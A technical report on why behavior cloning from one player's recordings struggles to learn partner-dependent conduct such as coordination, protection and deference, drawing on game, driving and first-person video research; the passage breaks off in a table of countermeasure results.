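# Why imitation from one player's perspective struggles to capture social and cooperative conduct

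## What a one-player recording holds and how a machine learns from it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of how another agent, usually a person, acted. It suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than specify. For example, nobody has written a complete scoring rule for good driving, but many people can drive, and a camera can record their drives. Researchers applied the method to steering cars in the late 1980s and have since applied it to helicopters, robot arms and video games (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

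Many of the records that machines learn from cover only one participant, such as a gamer's screen and keystrokes, the view from a worker's head camera, or a car's sensor data and path. A time-ordered record of what one participant observed and did is called an egocentric trajectory. The demonstrator is the person whose view and actions were recorded, and the imitator is the system trained to copy that person. An imitator can learn a good deal about walls, targets and tools from these recordings. Conduct that depends on other people, such as coordinating with them, protecting them or giving way to them, seems harder to learn because the recording holds only one side of the interaction.

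### Ana and Ben cross a yard

Ana and Ben are playing an online team game. They have to get from a ruined house to a bridge by crossing an open yard, which an enemy rifleman watches from a window. The sensible way to cross is for one of them to fire at the window while the other runs. Software on Ana's computer records her screen twenty times a second, along with every key press and mouse movement, but no software records Ben's screen or inputs. Ana is the demonstrator, and Ben is her partner, which in this report means any other person or agent in the scene whose conduct matters to the demonstrator.

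In the recording, Ana crouches in the doorway for four seconds and then sprints. Perhaps Ben said "go" over the voice channel, or she saw the flash of his gun at the edge of her screen, or she has crossed this yard with him thirty times and knows how long he takes to reload. The keystrokes are the same in each case. Her sprint is partner-dependent conduct, meaning that she would do something different if Ben's state or behavior changed and all else stayed the same. Stepping around a pile of rubble in the yard is not partner-dependent, since she would do it with or without him.

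Theorists model such situations as Markov games. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two-player version. At each step the game is in some state s, which contains everything that affects what happens next, including both players' positions, their ammunition and where the rifleman is looking. Ana picks an action a and Ben picks an action b at the same time. The next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Each player has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ana's policy is μ and Ben's is ν. The paper mainly treats games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas Ana and Ben want the same thing, but the transition rule has the same form in both cases.

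In that model both players see the whole state, but in the actual game Ana sees only part of it. We therefore add an observation o_t, the part of the state revealed to her at each step t. Ben receives a different observation. This is called partial observability. For example, two states that differ only in whether Ben's magazine is empty can look identical on Ana's screen. What she saw earlier may help her tell them apart, so her choices can depend on everything she has observed so far, not just the latest frame.

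A complete record of the match would have five entries per step: the state, two observations and two actions. Ana's log has two of the five:

o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_T, a_T

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) store their gameplay in this form, where each o is a frame of raw screen pixels and each a is the accompanying keyboard and mouse input.

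### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to learn from such a log is behavior cloning, which treats it as a supervised prediction problem. The imitator is a function π with adjustable numbers θ, typically a neural network. It takes in what Ana had observed up to some moment and puts out a probability for every action she might take next. Training adjusts θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

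L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

The loss takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to Ana's action at each step in the log, then averages these values. If the imitator gave her sprint a probability of 80%, that step contributes about 0.22 before averaging. If it gave 5%, the step contributes about 3.0. A cruder loss counts the steps at which the imitator's choice differs from hers. Many systems also give the imitator her earlier actions as input.

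Freihaut and colleagues give a closed form for the best solution when the situations are few enough to list and each player sees the full state. The imitator copies the frequencies in the log. If Ana was in some situation twenty times and sprinted in fifteen of them, the imitator sprints there with probability 75%. In a situation that never occurs in the log, it gives every action the same probability. A neural network would extrapolate from similar situations instead, but we can't tell from the log whether the extrapolation is right. Much therefore depends on coverage, the extent to which the log includes the situations the imitator will meet.

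The loss has no term for whether Ana survived or reached the bridge, and none for b. Ben appears in the training data only as pixels, in the frames where he is on screen.

### How the partner disappears into the environment

There is a respectable mathematical reason to treat Ben this way. Suppose his policy ν stays fixed. Then the chance that Ana's action a leads from s to s′ is an average over the things Ben might do, weighted by how often he does them:

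P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sprint gets Ana across alive 95% of the time if Ben is firing at the window and 30% of the time if he isn't, and that in this state Ben fires nine times in ten. Her chance of surviving is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.885. From her perspective, the yard is a place where sprinting works almost nine times in ten, and Ben's reliability is a fixed feature of it, like its width. Freihaut and colleagues point out that fixing one player's policy turns the game into a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single actor in an environment with fixed rules, and every method for single actors then applies.

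If the imitator takes Ana's place and its teammate fires only two times in ten, its chance of surviving the sprint falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 0.43. The imitator makes the same sprint from the same doorway, and the yard, the rifleman and the game's rules have not changed. The pile of rubble could not cause such a drop, because it has no policy to change.

Ben's policy ν has to stay fixed, but his actions can vary. He can wait when Ana waits and shift when she shifts, and the formula still holds, because her moves change the state and ν takes the state as its input. If he also relies on things he remembers, his memory has to count as part of the state. The formula stops describing the game when ν changes. This happens when a new teammate replaces Ben, or when Ben notices that the imitator playing as Ana is behaving oddly and stops relying on it. In the second case, the imitator's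 own behavior has changed the environment it learned in.

The formula averages over Ben's actions in a known state s, but Ana's log contains only what she observed. To estimate from the log what a sprint leads to, one must also average over the possible states behind each screen, including those with full magazines and those with empty ones.

### An older problem: errors that compound

For a long time, the best-known objection to behavior cloning was that its errors compound, a problem that arises even without partners. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that supervised learning normally assumes that test cases come from the same source as training cases. An imitator breaks this assumption as soon as it acts, because its own actions determine what it sees next. One mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it is more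 likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the chance of leaving the familiar path is roughly εT, and leaving can spoil the rest of the task, for a loss of up to T. The loss in performance can thus grow like εT², so doubling the length of a task may quadruple the loss. Their remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction, gradually shifting control from the demonstrator to the imitator, and they tested it on a racing game and a version of Super Mario.

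Foster and colleagues have since shown that the damage can grow in proportion to T rather than quadratically. This holds when the learner uses the logarithmic loss above and one set of parameters for all time steps, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. The result matches the known guarantees for methods that let the learner question the demonstrator during training. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to be comparable across lengths, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. The growth can still be quadratic when the demonstrator's choices are partly random.

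This is encouraging for cloning in general but less so for Ana's case. The proofs assume that the imitator's class of policies contains the demonstrator's own policy, and that the transition probabilities are the same in use as in the recording. If Ana was relying on Ben's voice, no function of her screen frames reproduces her policy. The transition probabilities also depend on how Ben plays, so they may change with a different partner.

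### Where the recordings come from now

Video games give the cleanest logs because a computer can store the picture and the inputs together. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2025) gathered the largest of the recent game collections, 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games, and used it to train a general game player by behavior cloning. Ordinary gameplay videos don't show what the player pressed, so they chose videos in which the player had overlaid a live picture of the controller, and trained a second model to read the buttons from it. Yue and colleagues instead had experienced players record themselves, which produced more than 8,300 hours of play and over 650 million image-action pairs. In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) also recorded players directly, because inferred inputs can differ from the real ones. They collected 5,000 hours from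 100 expert players in 21 games.

Teammates are common in this material. Yue and colleagues used games including Left 4 Dead 2 and Helldivers 2, both built around small squads. About four fifths of the roughly 5,180 hours in *AceAction-5M* (2026) come from Peacekeeper Elite, Valorant and Counter-Strike, shooters that people usually play in teams. The AI company Reka has released more than 10,000 hours of first-person footage from professional Counter-Strike 2 matches, and *EgoCS-400K* (2026) contains a similar amount from ten player viewpoints.

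A log of pixels, keys and mouse movements leaves out what teammates say to each other. An exception is PLAICraft, in which He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) recorded over 10,000 hours of multiplayer Minecraft with the players' microphones on. Cleaning the recordings may remove other signs of cooperation. Magne and colleagues kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half of the time, about 55% of the material, because a model trained on everything predicted "no input" too often. Yue and colleagues asked their players to leave out lobbies and waiting periods. Both choices make sense for teaching a machine to play, but a player who holds still so that a teammate can cross first may be pressing nothing, and a team can use the lobby to settle who goes first.

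Robotics researchers have turned to video from head-worn cameras. Ego4D, a landmark collection from 2021, has 3,670 hours. *ACE-Data-0* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 collection called EgoScale at 20,854 hours, and Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* holds 100,405 hours of manual work, at about seven hours per worker and without sound. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also lists HumanNet at 967,000 hours, though that includes third-person video. These collections are not quite logs in the sense above. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, stress that such video contains no robot commands, so developers have to derive training signals from it, for instance by reconstructing the hand movements and translating them for a robot. Ye and colleagues add that the wearer's hands often block the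 view of what they touch and that much of the surrounding scene stays out of frame. The part out of frame can easily include a workmate standing to one side.

Driving logs are smaller but come with better measurements. *ReDrive* (2026) describes two widely used sets, nuPlan, with about 1,200 hours from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and one from NVIDIA, with about 1,700 hours from 25 countries. An imitator may get few of these measurements. *SimWAM* (2026), for example, trains on the NVIDIA set using only the front camera and the car's own motion. The NVIDIA recordings are 20-second clips, and Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) argue in *CROWD* that clips of that length are poorly suited to studying how road users yield to each other over a longer encounter. Their own collection has 36,204 hours of continuous dashcam video, with no crashes and no record of the driver's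 controls.

### Four reasons a copy of Ana might fail Ben

Suppose a company trains an imitator on Ana's log and sends it across the yard with Ben, and the imitator runs at the wrong moment. At least four different problems could have caused this, and they need different remedies.

The log may lack the information she acted on. If Ben said "go" over the voice channel just as he opened fire, his plan influenced both her decision to run and her chances of surviving, but neither the plan nor the call is in the data. His plan is then a hidden confounder, something that influences both the demonstrator's action and the outcome but is missing from the imitator's data. The log contains a series of successful sprints from a doorway without the plan that made them succeed, and another thousand hours of similar logs would omit it too.

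In other cases, the recording contains the information but the imitator doesn't use it. The flash of Ben's gun may be in plain view at the edge of the frame. But Ana stands in the doorway for four seconds, or eighty frames, and an imitator can get nearly all of them right without using the flash, by repeating her previous input. It misses only the frame in which she starts to run. More data might well help here, since Yue and colleagues found that larger models trained on more footage relied more on the picture.

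Ben's reaction may also be a problem. Ana never ran before he fired, so the log doesn't show how he would react if she did. He might rush out after her, stay put, or fire late. A counterfactual response is what one participant would have done if another had acted differently. Once the imitator runs early, it depends on a counterfactual response from Ben that nobody has observed.

The same gap exists on Ana's side. Ben made it to the bridge in every recorded crossing. If he had gone down in the middle of the yard, Ana might have turned back for him under fire or kept running, and a hundred successful crossings are equally consistent with either response.

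## Coordination, protection and deference, and how to test for them

When Ana waits for Ben to fire before she runs, she is coordinating with him. If she went back into the yard to drag him out after he was hit, she would be protecting him, and if she let him pick the route to the bridge, she would be deferring to him. All three behaviors are partner-dependent, but each depends on different facts about Ben, so a tester has to change different things to find out whether an imitator has learned each one.

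Coordination means fitting one's act to another's, so what Ana should do depends on what Ben is doing or about to do. Protection means responding to another's need, when someone stands to lose something unless somebody acts. Without that need, the act would have no point. Deference means leaving to another a choice or a right of way that one could have taken oneself, so a driver stuck behind a closed barrier isn't deferring to anyone.

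| | Game | Driving | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Running while a teammate fires at the window | Adjusting speed so that two lanes merge one car at a time | Lifting one end of a table as the other person lifts theirs |
| Protection | Reviving a wounded teammate | Braking for a child who runs into the road | Turning a hot pan's handle away from a toddler |
| Deference | Letting a teammate choose the route | Letting an oncoming car go first through a narrow street | Asking before borrowing a housemate's bicycle |

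One act can fall under two headings. Ben's covering fire both coordinates with Ana's run and protects her. The definitions concern only behavior, so a driver who brakes for the child purely to avoid a lawsuit still protects the child.

### Changing only the partner

The usual test follows from the definition of partner-dependent conduct. Take one moment, change only the partner's state, and measure how far the imitator's action probabilities move. Let u stand for Ben's state, including what he is doing, and z for everything else in the scene. If the imitator takes action a with probability π(a | z, u), a common measure of the movement is

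D = ½ Σ_a |π(a | z, u) − π(a | z, u′)|

D runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete change. Suppose the imitator sprints 80% of the time when Ben is firing and 10% of the time when he isn't, and otherwise waits. Then D is 0.7. If it sprints 75% of the time in both cases, D is 0.

The imitator sees only frames, so the tester has to render the scene again with Ben's behavior changed. If the frames are the same as before, as when Ben only says "go", a D of 0 suggests that the imitator lacked the information it needed. If the frames now show the flash of Ben's gun, a D of 0 suggests that the imitator did not use a cue it could see.

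A large D doesn't show that the imitator's behavior shifts as Ana's would, because an imitator that runs while Ben reloads and waits while he fires would also score 0.7. A tester can rerun the imitator but not Ana, so the best substitutes are to search her log for nearly identical moments or to ask people what she was responding to.

The same idea has a form in information theory, called conditional mutual information:

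I(A; U | Z) = Σ p(z, u) π(a | z, u) log₂ [π(a | z, u) / p(a | z)]

The sum runs over all scenes, partner states and actions, and p(a | z) is the probability of the action averaged over Ben's possible states. The result is how many bits of information Ben's state provides about the action beyond what the rest of the scene provides. With the 80% and 10% above, the same imitator scores 0.40 bits if Ben fires half the time, 0.14 bits if he fires nine times in ten, and zero if he always fires. A responsive player can therefore look unresponsive in a log made with a very dependable partner, which is a good reason to vary Ben's state on purpose instead of computing the number from the log.

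### Cases that fool an observer

Suppose a grenade goes off behind Ana and Ben, and both run to the right. Neither is responding to the other, though they look coordinated. If z includes the grenade, the conditional information is correctly zero. If the grenade went off out of frame and the log has no sound, Ben's running will seem to carry information about Ana's, even if she never looked at him. We could test for this by keeping the explosion and making Ben stand still. Ana would still run, which would show that she wasn't responding to him.

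An imitator trained on such footage might learn to run when Ben runs, because his movement is the only visible sign of the explosion. It would then also run whenever he ran to fetch ammunition. So a tester has to check for both too much and too little dependence on the partner.

Restraint is hard to detect in a log. When Ben crosses Ana's line of fire, she doesn't shoot, and the log shows no input, just as it would if she were reading a message. Detecting her restraint requires comparing that moment with one when the same enemy is in the window, Ben is out of the way, and she shoots. Dropping idle stretches, as Magne and colleagues did, may remove the moments when she held back.

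Hesitation can also look like courtesy. Suppose a self-driving car stops at a junction and another driver goes first. One test of whether the car was yielding is to remove the other driver and see if it still stops for just as long. If it does, it was probably hesitating. If it drives on, it may still have been treating the other car as an obstacle, so a second test is to have the other driver wave it through. A car that was deferring should go, while one that was only avoiding an obstacle will probably stay where it is.

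*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which testing people's influence by deleting them one at a time is misleading. Two pedestrians block a car's path. If the tester deletes either one, the car still has to wait for the other, so the tester will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Deleting road users from driving scenes

To avoid this problem, Roelofs and colleagues asked people which road users mattered. They were studying motion forecasting, in which a model predicts a vehicle's path over the next few seconds from a map and everyone's recent movements. Forecasting the path of the vehicle that made the recording is close to cloning its driver, except that the model's predictions never affect the situations it faces next.

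Their scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of driving data. Labelers watched 20-second segments and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the recording vehicle. Five people labeled each scene, and a road user counted as "causal" if at least one of them marked it. Labelers were told to include doubtful cases. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as causal on average. About a quarter of these had been marked by only one labeler, so people evidently disagree about which road users influence a vehicle.

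The researchers then made four altered versions of the scenes. They deleted all the non-causal road users in the first, only as many of them as there were causal ones in the second, everything stationary in the third, and all the causal road users in the fourth. They measured error as the average distance between the vehicle's actual path and the closest of six predicted paths.

Deleting people who don't matter should not change a model's predictions, but it did. The average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 meters because increases in some scenes were partly offset by decreases in others. The average change per scene, ignoring its direction, was 0.141 meters, or 37.5% of the original error, and the figures for the other models ranged from about 25% to 35%. The error changed little in most scenes but by more than a meter in a few. In one of those, the model stopped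 predicting the right turn that the vehicle actually made.

The models were more sensitive to the road users that mattered. Deleting the causal road users changed the error by 0.145 meters on average, compared with 0.051 meters for an equal number of non-causal ones. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the non-causal ones had an effect because the models had learned coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant parking lot, or were using other cars to work out where the road was, much like running because Ben runs. More training data reduced the problem, as did randomly dropping stationary road users during training.

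The benchmark is better at detecting when a model relies on irrelevant road users than at checking how it responds to relevant ones, because nobody knows what path the vehicle would have taken once a pedestrian who affected it is removed from the scene.

Several later projects build on these labels or the idea behind them. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) extends Waymo's test of traffic simulators to cover the road users that are causal to the recording vehicle. In *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), Jost, Paparusso and colleagues repeated the deletions on two newer forecasters. Removing causal road users changed the error by 62% and 73%, and removing non-causal ones changed it by 13% and 17%. These forecasters reacted less to non-causal road users than those tested in 2022, though the models and the amount of training data also differ.

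Jost and colleagues also measured how much each road user helps a forecast, averaging over the possible combinations of the others, which handles the case of the two pedestrians. When they trained one forecaster five times from different random seeds, the neighbors that helped differed among the five copies almost as much as if they had been chosen at random. In another forecaster, the road users that people had labeled causal were only slightly more likely than the rest to improve the forecast. They then added a filter that passes information about neighbors only if it adds to what the vehicle's own motion reveals, which is the conditional information defined above. The filter made the models steadier but no better at identifying which road users mattered.

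In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) set aside the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, deleted those road users, and tested models trained on the remaining scenes. The error in the predicted final position was 21% higher than on scenes like those in training. With an ordinary random split of the data, the difference was under 1%. But a simple model given no data on other road users also did 12% worse, so a good part of the increase must come from the scenes themselves.

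### What accuracy and human-likeness ratings miss

Navarro and colleagues' results also show that accuracy is a poor guide to conduct toward others. On the random split, a forecaster called Wayformer missed the vehicle's final position by 2.3 meters, against 10.7 meters for the simple model. Yet Wayformer predicted a path that came within 25 centimeters of another road user in 6.1% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for the simple model. A third model, AutoBot, shows that accuracy and safety can go together. Its error of 2.5 meters was almost the same as Wayformer's, but its predicted paths came that close to another road user in only 1.6% of scenes.

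A model can predict much of a vehicle's motion over the next few seconds from that vehicle's recent motion alone. When Jost and colleagues hid every other road user from one forecasting model, its average error rose only from 1.05 to 1.12 meters, though another model did about 28% worse. A model can therefore ignore other people and still score nearly as well, especially because the moments when they make a difference are rare. The score also treats a one-meter error toward a pedestrian the same as a one-meter error away from one.

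Ratings of human-likeness, which researchers have collected for Counter-Strike bots, have a different weakness, which is that a rater usually sees each moment play out only once. The partner-change test compares two versions of the same moment in which the partner's state differs. A bot can move and pause naturally even if its timing has nothing to do with its teammates, and a rater may mistake hesitation in a doorway for politeness. Many human players also ignore their teammates, so a bot can look human without responding to its own.

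### Social judgment in first-person video

In another group of tests, models must judge what a person in a first-person video should do next. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about clips from Ego4D. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and helping conflicts with keeping a safe distance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Rezaei and colleagues attributed most of the models' errors to faulty reasoning about norms, and fewer than a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

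*NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed with those labels, mainly because the labels gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In *NoRA*'s own benchmark, which lets models propose actions freely, agreement between annotators was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to choose. Some of the gap between the models' scores and a perfect score may therefore reflect differences of opinion.

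*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. It took 543 EgoNormia questions in which another person was present and replaced the last option, "none of the above", with something that person was visibly doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 32.4%, and it chose the other person's action more than half the time. When the replacement was an action from an unrelated video, its accuracy fell only to 62.6%. The model plainly detected the other person but mistook that person's action for its own.

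Their main benchmark uses scenes in which copying someone else is clearly wrong. A model viewing a baseball game from the umpire's position behind home plate, for example, shouldn't choose to swing the bat. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%, and the one person they tested scored 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 50.9% when the right answer was to act and 94.3% when it was to watch or wait. Training on existing questions and answers about first-person video lowered the average score of five open models from 29.9% to 18.2%, when guessing would give about 30%. The result may not carry over to behavior cloning, which is a different kind of training, but it is evidence that first-person footage doesn't automatically teach a model to tell its own actions from other people's.

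Models can score much higher when they only have to interpret a scene. *EgoLink* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in a recent competition correctly answered 92.6% of questions about the emotions, motives and intentions in first-person videos. However, the entrants had trained on similar questions, and the organizers warn that such questions can contain shortcuts. They tried to remove questions that a model could answer without watching the video.

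Acting on what one sees appears to be harder. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro everyday goals in 550 simulated first-person scenes, where the quickest way to the goal could involve cutting a queue, failing to give way, or going ahead of an elderly person. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of cases but respected the unstated norm in only 24.7%. They did better when the prompt named the general kind of norm, and better still when it stated the rule. Gemini 3 Pro benefited more from a description of the relevant people and objects in the scene than from a list of general norms. It seems to have known the rules well enough but missed what in the scene called for them.

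*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses arbitrary invented rules, such as a queue that has to bend in a certain way, so that models can't rely on familiar ones. The model plays a newcomer in a grid world and sees where everyone is, what they do, and who gets a penalty. The strongest of the models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished its task without breaking the hidden rule in 55.3% of trials. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being penalized, but they learned little from watching the other characters.

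## Why learners miss cues about other people that are in the recording

Suppose Ben is shot in the middle of the yard, and Ana's screen shows him on his knees, outlined in red. She turns back and revives him. The recording contains what an imitator needs to learn the rescue, but the imitator may still fail to learn it. This is because training rewards it very little for using what the screen shows about Ben, and it can often predict Ana's next input more easily from something else.

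### What a rescue is worth to the loss

A ten-minute match recorded at twenty frames a second has 12,000 frames. Say the rescue turns on 40 of them, or two seconds. One imitator takes Ben's injury into account and gives Ana's actual input a probability of 0.95 on those frames. Another ignores Ben and gives it 0.5, and the two are equally good everywhere else. Their average losses differ by

(40 / 12,000) × ln(0.95 / 0.5) ≈ 0.002 nats

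where a nat is the unit of the loss when the logarithm is the natural one. The partner-blind imitator could make up the whole difference by raising the probability it gives to Ana's inputs on the other 11,960 frames from 90% to 90.2%, perhaps by predicting a little better how she takes corners. A developer comparing average losses would then see two equally good models, one of which leaves Ben in the yard.

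The benefit of attending to Ben may be even smaller. Once Ana has turned around, she holds down the forward key, and an imitator that receives her earlier inputs can predict the rest of the run by repeating the last one. Only predicting the turn requires seeing Ben. If the turn lasts a single frame and the imitator gives it a probability of 5% instead of 95%, its average loss rises by only 0.00025 nats.

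Still, the reward is above zero, so an ideal learner with unlimited data would use the injury. Real learners sometimes pick up very rare actions too. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki trained agents on human games in which crafting a wooden pickaxe made up about 0.01% of the data. When the agents had the materials, they consistently gave that action a probability of over 50%. They were much worse at placing a crafting table when they needed one, and giving rare actions more weight in training did not improve the results.

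The pickaxe was an easy case because the network received the player's inventory as numbers, with a direct connection to its output, so it didn't have to find the cue in the picture. It also received no past frames, so it couldn't just repeat what the player had been doing. Ben's injury is a harder case because it is a small part of a moving picture, and most imitators that receive that picture also receive a lot of Ana's recent past.

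### Mistaking an effect for a cause

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explained in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* how extra information can make an imitator worse. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes and the light stays on while she keeps her foot down, so it is on in nearly every frame in which she is braking. A network can predict her braking from the light, which is easier than learning to detect pedestrians.

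When the network drives, the dashboard light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it never starts braking. Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal this mistake, because in those a human driver's braking still turns on the light. If the developers cover the dashboard in the training images, the network has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives well. The network's mistake is called causal confusion, which means that an imitator relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of on what caused it.

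De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In the Atari games, they printed it as a small digit on the screen. Imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator that saw the digit predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

They also cited an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V. An imitator that was given the car's past path fitted held-out driving better than one that wasn't, but it covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with large variation).

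A rescue can produce the same confusion. Many games show a progress bar while one player revives another. The bar appears after Ana presses the key and stays until she lets go, so an imitator can use the bar, rather than Ben's posture, to predict that she is holding the key for nearly the whole revival. When the imitator later stands next to a wounded teammate, it does nothing because there is no bar.

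Timing errors in the recording can have a similar effect. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a general game-playing model from ByteDance, reports that small delays made the logged inputs lag behind the frames. A frame could then already show the result of the input paired with it, and a model trained on such pairs learns to infer what the player has just done instead of deciding what to do. The developers corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor on screen.

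### Copying one's own last action

The most common false cue seems to be the demonstrator's own previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Like Ana waiting in the doorway, a driver at a red light keeps doing the same thing, braking, for hundreds of frames, so the rule "repeat the last action" fails only on the frame when the light changes. A car following that rule would stay at the light forever, because its own last action was always to brake.

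This happens only when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can recover past actions from its input. Recovering them is easy even if the developers withhold the key presses, since two successive frames show how the camera moved.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots by measuring how well a small network could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The imitators were more repetitive than the experts in all six cases. For a hopping robot, the imitator's prediction error was about one-eighth of the expert's. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move. In general, the more repetitive an imitator was compared with its expert, the worse it performed.

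Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, worked out roughly when copying wins. Let ε be the share of frames in which the demonstrator's action changes unpredictably, and suppose the copying rule has an error of 1 on those frames and 0 on the others. Its average error is then ε. The policy that would do best in the world also fits the recording imperfectly, because the demonstrations are noisy and the network has limits. If its average error is E, training favors copying whenever

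E > ε

The argument is informal, as they acknowledge, but it explains why a high frame rate makes the problem worse. Recording Ana at forty frames a second instead of twenty would halve ε, even though she did the same things. In the *Game-TARS* data, more than 90% of actions repeated the previous one.

### Forecasters that ignored the neighbors

Models that forecast how people and vehicles will move offer more direct evidence about partners. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) measured how much each input contributed to a forecast's accuracy. On three standard collections of pedestrian and traffic recordings, the leading models used only the past path of the person or vehicle they were forecasting. They did not use information about neighbors, although they had components designed to do so.

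When Makansi and colleagues trained the models on tracked movements from sports games, where players respond to each other much more, the models did use information about other people. The designs could therefore learn interaction, but the street recordings contained too little of it for them to learn from. These models receive everyone's position as numbers, so trouble reading pixels can't explain why they neglected other people in the street recordings.

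Newer forecasters do respond to their neighbors, but often in the wrong way. Jost and colleagues found that a few neighbors improved a forecast and many others made it worse, and the two effects nearly canceled out. The harmful effect was much stronger on new scenes than on the training scenes, which suggests that the model had memorized coincidences. An imitator that learns to respond to Ben may likewise respond to the wrong things about him.

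### Does scale cure it?

Yue and colleagues asked whether larger models and more data reduce causal confusion without any special remedy. They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The network receives five numbers: whether there is an obstacle, whether it braked on the previous step, and three that are random noise. It has to decide whether to brake, and the training data contain only perfect driving. They scored each network by

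c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light)

When an obstacle first appears, the light is not yet on, and just after the obstacle has gone, the light is still on. Both situations occur in the data, but only briefly. A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores 2.2, and one that treats them alike scores zero.

A linear network can represent the perfect policy here, but training made no progress toward it. Every network with nonlinear layers approximately learned the policy, and deeper ones learned faster. So a learner may miss a cue that is in its data and that it could easily represent, because training doesn't lead the learner to it.

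Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours of play. The models saw up to 200 past steps, including the player's true inputs, which they could copy. To measure how much a model relied on the picture, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the inputs unchanged. The causality score is how much the model's predictions changed, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

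The score generally rose with both model size and data, except on the smallest dataset of about 30 million frames. The largest model did best in a simple shooting game, scoring 37 (hits made minus hits taken), while the three smaller ones scored 24, 21 and 28 in order of size. But each doubling of the data removes only about 15% of the part of the loss that more data can remove, according to the curve fitted to the largest model's test loss.

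Relying on the picture is a necessary first step, because an imitator that only repeats its own inputs can't respond to Ben at all. But swapping a whole frame changes the walls, targets and teammates together, so a model that steered by walls and targets and ignored every teammate could still get a high score. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, so it measures how much the picture influences a model, whether or not that influence is correct. Running the partner-change test on models of each size would isolate the effect of teammates, and the squad games in the dataset should make that feasible.

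One result from the same project suggests that models still have trouble learning important but inconspicuous acts by imitation. In a maze in the shooter Quake, the player must press three red buttons to open a door. The human players often pressed them while turning, so in the recordings, pressing a button looks much like walking past it. Yue and colleagues report that their model pressed all three in only about 20% of trials. With the instruction "press the red button", it did so in about 80%, though they made only five runs in each condition. The model could evidently find and press the buttons, but it had not learned to do so reliably from imitation alone. Helping a wounded teammate is probably harder to learn, since he moves around and needs help at unpredictable times.

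Some cues also disappear before the network can learn from them. Yue and colleagues shrink each frame to 192 by 192 pixels. If the original is 1,920 pixels wide, a distant teammate shrinks from 30 pixels wide to 3, and a larger network can't restore the lost detail.

### Countermeasures

The simplest remedy is to leave past information out of the input. Kanervisto and colleagues did this after finding that past frames hurt their agents, and an imitation-trained Counter-Strike agent also did better without past inputs. But a single frame doesn't show whether Ben is slowing down or how long he has been reloading.

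Wen and colleagues measured this trade-off in CARLA, a driving simulator, on its hardest standard test, which has the most pedestrians and traffic. They ran the test once with the car's speed as an input and once without it, which forced the imitator to infer the speed from past frames. The table shows the percentage of test drives each imitator completed.

| Training method | Speed given | Speed withheld |
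|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Frame history | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| History, with past frames randomly dropped | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| History, with traces of the last action removed | 35.7 | 27.4 |
| History, with more weight on action changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |
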